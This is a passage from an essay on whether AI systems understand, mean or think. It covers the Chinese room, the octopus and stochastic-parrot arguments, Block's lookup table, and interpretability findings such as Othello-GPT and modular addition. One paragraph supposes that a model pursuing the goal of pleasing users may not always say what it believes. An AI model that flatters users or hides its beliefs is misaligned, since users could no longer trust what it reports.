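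The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding the person was unaware of. Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, since the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is what is in dispute. He added that by this standard his stomach would understand things too, because digestion can be described as processing information. The stomach is a poor comparison, since no one has described digestion in a way that predicts sensible answers to questions. The charge of begging the question is fairer, but it applies to Searle as well, because his evidence is what the man notices about himself, while the systems reply holds that the whole system understands, not the man. Neither side wins this exchange, which is worse for Searle because he claimed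 to have shown that no program could ever be enough.

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, since most people know this from having seen, made or eaten one. But they argue that a computer in a robot with a camera, legs and arms might learn it as a child does. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to move its arms, so he has none of the perceptions or goals that an onlooker would ascribe to the robot. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply has already admitted that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols.

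Jerry Fodor, who believed that thinking is computation, readily agreed with John Searle that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. But he argued that a computer's states could be about the world if they had the right causal connections to it. In his view, Searle had tried only one connection, through a little man in the head, which was obviously the wrong kind, and had concluded that none would work. Fodor conceded that nobody knew what the right connections were, and philosophers still have no agreed account of them. The philosopher Tim Crane thought that if the man in Searle's thought experiment, having memorised the rules for handling Chinese symbols, started to act in the world of Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant.

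In his later work, Searle tied meaning closely to consciousness. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defended him against the systems reply, similarly argued that a robot could have every symbol connected to the world and still lack the feeling of understanding. If understanding requires that feeling, better sensors will never be enough. But the argument then depends more on a theory of consciousness than on the difference between shapes and meanings.

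Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived meaning. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into an internal state that we say means "quarter". If someone ships the machine to Panama and people there choose it to accept a local coin of the same size, the same state comes to mean the local coin. Its meaning depends on its function. Dennett thinks that human brain states are no different, except that natural selection gave them their functions. If he is right, people's thoughts have derived meaning too, and machines lack no kind of meaning that people have. Many philosophers find this incredible because it seems to imply that there may be no definite answer to what someone is thinking about. Dennett accepted that implication, as his treatment of Ella shows.

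### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on paper or sounds, and meaning as the relation between these forms and what people use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained on form alone can't learn this relation, because its training data contain only the forms.

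Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works well for small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it may get away with a reply like "Great idea!", because B used to say such things. Finally, A is attacked by a bear, reports that she has only some sticks, and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be unable to help.

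This forecast was wrong, since language models now give sensible advice about bears, even to people armed only with sticks. The models have an advantage over the octopus because they were trained on a great deal of writing about bears and sticks, while it had listened to only two people. But the claim about meaning doesn't depend on the forecast. Someone who couldn't read Chinese but had memorised every Chinese text on bears might also be able to produce the right advice.

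*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues, offers an explanation of why the text a model produces seems so meaningful if it has no meaning for the model. The paper, which is mostly about the risks and costs of ever larger language models, describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how probable the combinations are, with no reference to what the words mean. When people talk, the listener works out what the speaker is trying to say, partly by guessing what the speaker knows and wants. People do this so automatically that they also do it with text that no one meant anything by. On this account, readers themselves supply the coherence they find in a model's output.

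Bender has not softened since. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines".

### Does meaning require intentions?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye make this line of thought more explicit. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. They conclude that what language models produce is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

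They support the first premise mainly with examples of ambiguous words. A woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Therefore, what Sita had in mind settled the meaning of "bat", even though her audience had a better interpretation available. The same goes for "boot", which can be footwear or part of a car, and for "tall", which may mean tall for a five-year-old. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that even when a word is not ambiguous in English, something about the speaker must determine which conventions apply, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. The intentions can be quite undemanding. It is enough that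 Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", and she needn't think about language at all.

To support the second premise, they compare how Sita and a language model would answer someone who asks the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita's answer comes from remembering that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is nearby. They say the model has no memories of trains or neighbourhoods, only of which tokens tend to occur together. This part of the argument matters most for reasoning because, if they are right, the model does not get from facts about trains to a conclusion about a route, whatever its output looks like.

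Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's evidence is weaker than they suggest. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. This is true when the word enters the network, but each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the numbers soon differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Whether such differences amount to concepts depends on what is inside the network, and researchers have looked for evidence there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, so any intention a model had would be to predict the next one. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct solutions or for responses that people prefer, and it isn't obvious that a system trained this way could aim only at prediction.

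Opponents of the argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen deny the first premise, or at least weaken it until it is easy to satisfy. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. It was Gödel who proved it, but Lucy has still said something false *about Peano*, although she knows nothing else about him, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model picks up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also takes an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke gave the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person got the name from other people but is not using it for the emperor.

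Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny the first premise. They hold that a name in a model's output can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information about that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the argument's assumption that meaning fundamentally involves a relation to things in the world. They hold that a word gets its meaning from its place in a network of related concepts, much of which a model could recover from text. This account works best for a word like "and", whose meaning may be little more than the inferences it allows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow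 the same pattern without meaning "and". Dennett's followers can accept the first premise and deny the second, because they think a model has intentions if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well enough.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn a great deal from chatbots. They attribute this to what they call ersatz meaning, which readers give to a text by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They adapt a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling in sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* reports that Putnam thought most people would deny that the ant had made a picture of Churchill. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version, the trail looks like the sentence about the bat. The comparison captures the missing intention but not the reliability of language models. An ant's trail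 resembles a sentence by luck and would be a hopeless source of information about bats, while a language model's answers are often right. That reliability needs an explanation, even if the explanation doesn't involve intentions.

### Libraries and new names

One possible explanation is that models pass on the meaning of the text they were trained on. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared them to libraries and printing presses, which spread what people know without knowing anything. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea, which they call bibliotechnism, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, because someone with beliefs and intentions produced them. A photocopy of the page is also about Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier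 by accident, but its meaning is derivative because it comes from the biographer through the right kind of causal chain.

The obvious difficulty is that language models write sentences that no one has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address it by considering simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training text. Each word it prints has a meaning because it is a kind of copy, but if the words happened to form a sentence, the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because it would be a fluke. A second program takes a human sentence and swaps in another name, giving, say, "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the original's structure. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a subtler property, which they call intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand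 the text according to the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text produce more of it, but they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute this by imagining a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose writings happen to look exactly like ours. A model trained on those writings would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so they conclude that it responds only to statistics and not to intelligibility. But the example assumes that people could mean such different things and still write the same text. People write that bats fly largely because bats do fly, and if "bat" meant teapot, the written record would normally look different. What people mean affects what they write, although the writing may not be enough to fix the meaning of every word.

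Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have been defending. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. The model wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one had used it for him before, so the model can't have been copying anyone's earlier use. They also describe a purer case, which they think such models could easily handle. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then describes it, so even the things named did not exist until the model produced them.

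A defender of the library view must find some human intention that gives the new name its reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's responses in training might supply it, but models without this training seem able to introduce names as well.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to be meaningful, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures. But then the same model would produce meaningful text if one team built it as a chatbot and meaningless text if another built it to measure the probability of sentences.
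- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the same prompt could come from a program that strings words together at random.
- Readers might supply it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising answer, but it threatens to make too much meaningful. If frogs evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from them, but the croak would not be an English word.

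If models have beliefs and intentions, then the model introduced the name as a person would, and there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count the case as some evidence for views like Dennett's. They stress that beliefs in this sense require neither consciousness nor much intelligence, since on many views spiders and fish have them too.

The evidence is modest. In the Robespierre case, the user asked for a new name, and the description that picks him out consists of old words, so most of the reference could still come from people. The random prompt is meant to rule this out, but without a user or a reader, it is much less clear that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a librarian's compromise, on which most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names do not refer. The drawback is that some apparently meaningful text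 would then mean nothing.

### What images, tools and bodies change

Searle's argument applies to every program, regardless of its training or what is attached to it. A camera's output reaches a computer as numbers, which for the man in the room are just more symbols to match. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, so it no longer covers the many leading chatbots that have also been trained on images. If the octopus had received captioned photographs along with the messages, it could have learned to pick out a coconut, at least in a picture. Tools connect a model to the world in a different way. When a model looks up the weather, the text it receives depends on the current temperature in a real town, and when it runs a piece of code, it gets an error message if the code is wrong. Both results can correct the model, whereas the octopus received no correction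 while it was only listening.

The scope of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is harder to determine. Their first premise concerns anyone or anything that uses words. Part of their case for the second depends on models being trained only on text, so training on images as well weakens that part. But they also point out that the type of network behind most language models can process images, brain scans or proteins equally well once these are converted to numbers, and cannot distinguish which of them the numbers encode. If this were a decisive objection, it would also count against brains, because a nerve impulse does not show whether it came from an eye or an ear. Brains presumably distinguish them through how their parts are connected to one another and to the body, and a machine might do the same.

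A body might give a machine more than extra information. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Someone who says that it is raining has usually felt rain and been annoyed at forgetting an umbrella. Tom Ziemke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that a robot with several layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. Such a robot might have to keep its battery charged and its motors cool. A low battery reading would then matter to whether the robot kept working, even if no one interpreted it. Searle would say that the reading was one more symbol for the man in the room. Anyone who accepts Fodor's reply would ask what the reading does inside the machine and how it affects the robot's next action.

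## The view that inner structure decides

The philosopher Ned Block agrees with Searle that good answers don't prove that a machine thinks but, unlike Searle, he believes that some systems that only manipulate symbols could be intelligent. In his view, whether a machine is intelligent depends on how it gets from the question to the answer. Block argues for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that has a stored reply to everything anyone could say to it.

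### A conversation from a table

Block's target was an idea that goes back to Turing. In 1950, Turing suggested replacing the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether a judge, conversing with it by teletype, could tell it from a person. Block thought the test's weakness was its reliance on judges, since ELIZA's simple tricks had fooled some people, and a prejudiced judge might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. He therefore gave the idea a stronger form, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

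His machine has that capacity. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one of them in which the second speaker's remarks make sense. To give the machine a definite personality, they might choose replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for an hour on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

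Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant until one learns how he does it. But Block says that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, would be just as unintelligent, so copying isn't quite the problem. He thinks the machine lacks a certain richness in how it processes information, though he admitted that he couldn't say much about this richness, except that it might involve general principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do. If Martians traded with us and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds turned out to work quite differently from ours.

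Nobody could build the table, because it would need far more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block cites an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark, but the interrogator would still have 10¹⁵ choices at each of 50 turns, which leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block answers that size doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and if a machine could conceivably have the capacity without the intelligence, the two are not the same thing.

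Dennett proposed a way round this in 1978, in response to an early version of the paper. He wanted to require that an intelligent system avoid the exponential growth that makes the table so large. Block replied that anyone who adds this requirement has conceded his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block seems right about that, but the requirement also makes his example less useful against real machines. No physical system can store a reply to everything, so one that copes with a wide range of new remarks must use some method that needs less storage, but this doesn't establish what that method is. Block himself suggests that a smaller table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who would get bored and inattentive in such a test.

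*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One example might be a table completed last year, which would contain nothing about this morning's news. Block had already considered that case and answered that a castaway can be intelligent without knowing any news.

### A two-part test for beliefs and desires

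Language models are far too small to be tables of this kind, so anyone who shares Block's view has to ask what is inside them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act, because nearly every philosophical theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two. A weather map, for instance, represents the world but has no dispositions to act. In an earlier draft, Goldstein and Levinstein said outright that language models with both would have beliefs and desires, but the introduction to the published version omits that sentence.

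Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a state to represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them:

- The state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Researchers check this with a probe, a small separate program that they train to read some fact off the model's activations, the numbers its network produces while processing a text.
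- The state affects what the system does. After "I ate these", a model expects "apples". If editing the numbers that seem to stand for the plural makes "apple" more likely, the model was using them.
- The state takes part in something like ordinary reasoning. When Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various home-made objects counted as mops, it behaved much like human subjects, giving more weight to an object's structure and use than to its maker's purpose. They did not themselves conclude that it had a causal model of mops.
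- The states are related to one another as the things they represent are. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had seen only text, the numerical codes that computers use for various reds, and it could then match codes to blues.
- The states exist because some process selected them for this job. In animals the process is evolution, and in a language model it is training.

The evidence isn't all favourable. For example, some models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" failed when researchers asked about it in the form "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that systems can meet the conditions to different degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little. But they think the evidence that language models represent the world is quite strong.

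They are much less sure about stable dispositions to act. Some evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder, which suggests that it could take the other player's position into account. Better evidence comes from coding agents, which break a request into smaller tasks, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. We would naturally say that such an agent believes the code has a bug and wants to fix it.

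On the other hand, the agent gets its goal from a user's instructions and often starts each session with no memory of the last. Its instructions and the several stages of its training all shape its behaviour, and they may conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious difficulty. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, whereas a system with a goal should pursue it however someone phrases the request.

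Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one that wants to beat you at chess has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply is rather too easy to defend, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. It would need a prediction about what the model will not do. Goldstein and Levinstein call their conclusion about action tentative and the data "not decisive". They expect the question to be easier for people who judge by inner structure than for those who judge by behaviour alone, since researchers can inspect every number inside a language model.

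### Concepts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use such inspections to argue that language models have some understanding. In their view, understanding means grasping connections, and it has three tiers. The first connects the many appearances of a single thing into a concept, the second connects concepts into facts about the state of the world, and the third connects many facts through a principle. They describe what researchers have found inside networks for each tier.

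Their main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, which may appear in a text by name, as "the colored bridge in SF", or in another language. A model that predicts text well has to treat all of these as references to the same bridge. The activations at each layer of the network form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that a model represents a concept as a direction in that space, and represents it more strongly the further the point lies in that direction. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and a single artificial neuron rarely corresponds to anything recognisable.

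To separate the directions, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. This network learned to reconstruct each list of activations from only a few items in a very large set. Researchers call these items features, and the team found millions of them. One was active when a text in any language described the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received a picture of it. Other bridges might activate it weakly, but it reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge, so it wasn't simply a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

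Templeton and colleagues then amplified the feature, and the model steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

This shows that the feature affects what the model writes in a way that fits the bridge. But setting the feature ten times beyond its normal range could have effects that it never has in ordinary use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses it. Researchers also disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features that a model relies on.

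### Facts about a changing world

A network can store fixed facts, such as the bridge's location in San Francisco, in weights that link one feature to another. Keeping track of a changing situation is harder. The best evidence that a language model can do it comes from the board game Othello. On each move, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show what is on the board, because a disc that was black three moves ago may be white now.

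Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to continue games with moves that were nearly always legal. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The model did equally well on those games.

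Li compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window while two friends play a board game and call out their moves. The crow then begins calling out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on their board. When they move some of the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It is then hard to deny that the crow has been using the seeds to keep track of the game.

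Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the Othello board in the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, often failed to tell whether a square was black, white or empty. More complex probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when they identified whose disc was on a square instead of its colour. The model represented the board from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Both teams also edited the activations to change a disc's colour or erase a disc in this representation. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

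This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not that it plays by a few neat rules. Nanda and colleagues found that it seemed to rely less on the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. Lin and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein cite, suggest that it uses thousands of very specific rules to get from the board to its moves. Othello is also a small, closed world. Tracking 64 squares is much easier than finding the laws behind what one observes, so researchers have separately tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics.

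### Principles

Beckmann and Queloz's example for the highest tier is a network that learned modular addition. This is addition on a loop, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums modulo 113, in which one subtracts 113 whenever the total reaches 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and kept others back as a test.

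At first the network behaved like Block's table. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights to find out how it was now getting its answers.

The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle divided into 113 steps, each 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees. The number 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees, and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. They add up to 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

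It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

For 55 and 71, that is (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722), which comes to 0.75, the cosine of 41.4 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, so this circle barely separates them from 13.

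To separate them, the network does the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. If, for illustration, a second circle turned 40 times as fast as the first, one step on it would be about 127 degrees. The number 14 would then score −0.61 on that circle and only 0.39 in total, against 2 for the correct answer. The number 61 would score 0.998 on the fast circle but −0.89 on the slow one. Two circles are not quite enough, since 16 would still score 1.91 in total, and the trained network used five.

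The change was more gradual than the test scores suggested. Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different points in training and found that the circular method had been forming while the network still depended on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply once the network began to lose those answers. The researchers had penalised large weights during training, which favours one compact method over many separate memories. Without this penalty, the network did not switch to the circular method.

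Beckmann and Queloz regard the result as principled understanding, because a single method now connects thousands of sums that the network at first stored separately. The network does more than recall, but a pocket calculator also has a general method of addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. One could reply that the network found its method while engineers designed the calculator's, but then the mechanism's history matters as well as its structure. The network also can't explain its method or use it to work out what day of the week it will be in ten days. It has the part of understanding that lets one handle new cases, but only for one type of sum.

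### Many small rules

The evidence from large language models is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how researchers at Anthropic traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku answers certain questions and found that it sometimes combines separately stored facts in several steps. This looks much more like reasoning than looking up an answer does. For ordinary addition, Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies that found operations with more than one modulus. In one of these studies, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many partial heuristics, each of which helps with some sums but can't produce the answer alone.

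If 55 + 71 is now treated as an ordinary sum, one heuristic might favour every answer from 120 to 129, and another every answer ending in 6. Neither gives the answer alone, but only 126 satisfies both. If the first heuristic were slightly off and favoured 130 to 139, the model would answer 136. A person carrying digits on paper could make the same mistake, but for a different reason.

Like these heuristics, each circle in the modular-addition network leaves several answers possible, and the correct one gets the highest score only when the circles' scores are added together. But the circles all follow the same formula and cover every sum, whereas separately learned heuristics may leave gaps or conflict. A collection of heuristics could therefore come fairly close to a general method without being one, and observers who saw only correct answers wouldn't know how close it came.

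Beckmann and Queloz conclude that both kinds of mechanism coexist in the same model. They don't think it makes sense to ask whether language models in general understand or merely memorise, since one model may recall a quotation word for word, estimate a sum with heuristics and follow a general procedure for another task. Othello-GPT may change methods within one game. People mix methods too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that language models differ from us in how many dissimilar mechanisms they use in parallel. This makes their performance harder to interpret, because a correct answer to one question doesn't show which mechanism will produce the next one.

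### From correlation to representation

These cases all depend on the claim that some activations represent a bridge, a board or a number. Correlation alone doesn't establish this. Suppose Othello-GPT had stored only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board from the list, even though the model had never done so. This is unlikely because linear probes can recover the board, and they only add up weighted activations, which is too simple a procedure for playing through a game. But the model might still hold the information without using it. Beckmann and Queloz mention a similar worry about climate simulations. Someone with the right knowledge could find jet streams in a simulation's numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands them.

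Editing the activations can show whether the model uses its internal board. If changing one disc on that board changes the model's moves in just the way the rules of Othello require, the model was relying on the board. The Othello edits are more convincing evidence of use than the bridge experiment, because the researchers could say in advance exactly which moves should become legal. A model that the edits had merely confused would have been very unlikely to choose those moves.

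A causal role is still not enough. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, and bending it by hand turns on the heating. If correlation and a causal role were enough, even a thermostat would represent its room. Othello-GPT has more structure: it represents all 64 squares using the same scheme and combines them to find legal moves, even for positions that were not in its training data, including some that no legal game could reach. This may be part of the richness that Block found missing from his table. Such structure is a matter of degree, however, and neither Block nor Goldstein and Levinstein say how much of it a thinking system needs.

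None of this would persuade Searle. The man in his room could keep track of an Othello game by moving marks on paper, and someone could change his next move by altering them, but he need not know that he was playing a game. The structure also doesn't settle what the marks are about, since the same pattern would fit any game with equivalent rules, much as MYCIN's rules could have been about car engines. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that several things can share a structure, and they suggest combining structure with other conditions, such as what training selected the states to do. In that case, inner structure can show that a system follows a method, but what the method is about depends partly on the system's history.

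The disagreement with Dennett is narrower. Someone who takes the intentional stance can use what researchers find inside a model to predict its behaviour in untried cases. For most real systems, this evidence and further tests of behaviour should eventually support the same conclusion, as they did when the modular-addition network stopped memorising. But a machine like Block's can sometimes be built. A complete table of sums modulo 113 has only 12,769 entries, would fit easily on a phone, and would always give the same answers as the trained network. If prediction is all that matters, there is no reason to say that one of them adds and the other doesn't. For Block, however, the table only repeats sums that someone or something else has already done.

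## The view that intelligence means generality

The network that learned to add modulo 113 can't do anything else, not even add modulo 114. The same is true of a complete table of those sums. Many AI researchers think this limitation matters more than how the network and the table get their answers. They can agree that the network reasons about its sums, or that MYCIN reasoned about infections and worked towards a recommendation, but they won't call a system intelligent until it can handle many kinds of problem, including some that nobody prepared it for.

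François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) traces the disagreement to two old definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined it in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy, according to a later paraphrase, saw AI as making machines do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for. MYCIN counts as AI only under Minsky's definition.

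### A chimpanzee and ten boxes

An animal can reason towards a goal without much breadth of ability. In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an experiment that Döhl published in 1970. The experimenter locks some food in a transparent box and puts the key in a second locked transparent box. The key to that box is in a third, and so on through five boxes. Another series of five boxes leads to no food. Offered two keys, chimpanzees can learn to choose the one that opens the series leading to the food.

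To do this by reasoning, the animal has to start from the box that holds the food, see which key opens it, find the box that holds that key, and continue back to the two keys on offer. MYCIN worked backwards in the same way, from the recommendation it had to make to the questions it asked the physician.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with a much longer chain of cause and effect. A squirrel eats a nut, turns some of it into fat, survives the winter on the fat, mates, and has young months later. Animals like food because natural selection favoured those whose tastes led to offspring. But a chimpanzee that can work back through five boxes can't work out the connection between eating and having offspring, so it pursues food without knowing why it came to want it.

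Döhl tested only the boxes. The claim about offspring is based on the length and variety of the second chain, though few people would dispute it. The chimpanzee also seems to understand keys and boxes rather well, so it is reasoning and pursuing a goal with a very narrow understanding rather than with none. A wider understanding wouldn't necessarily change the goal, since people who know why they evolved to like sweet food still like it.

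### Success in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared many definitions of intelligence by psychologists and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and gets the coins if it is right. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what it has to do for the reward differs between environments. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. They define the universal intelligence of an agent *π* as:

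Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, described only by the probability that it will take each action after any given history. The formula leaves out how the agent works inside.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, provided that the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
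- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. As with Dennett's bar code, regularity makes the description shorter.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of *k*, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent answers 10, so they want a measure that usually rewards that answer.

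*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A problem with the weights is that nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments with very short descriptions, so two agents could differ enormously in their ability to practise medicine and still have almost the same score.

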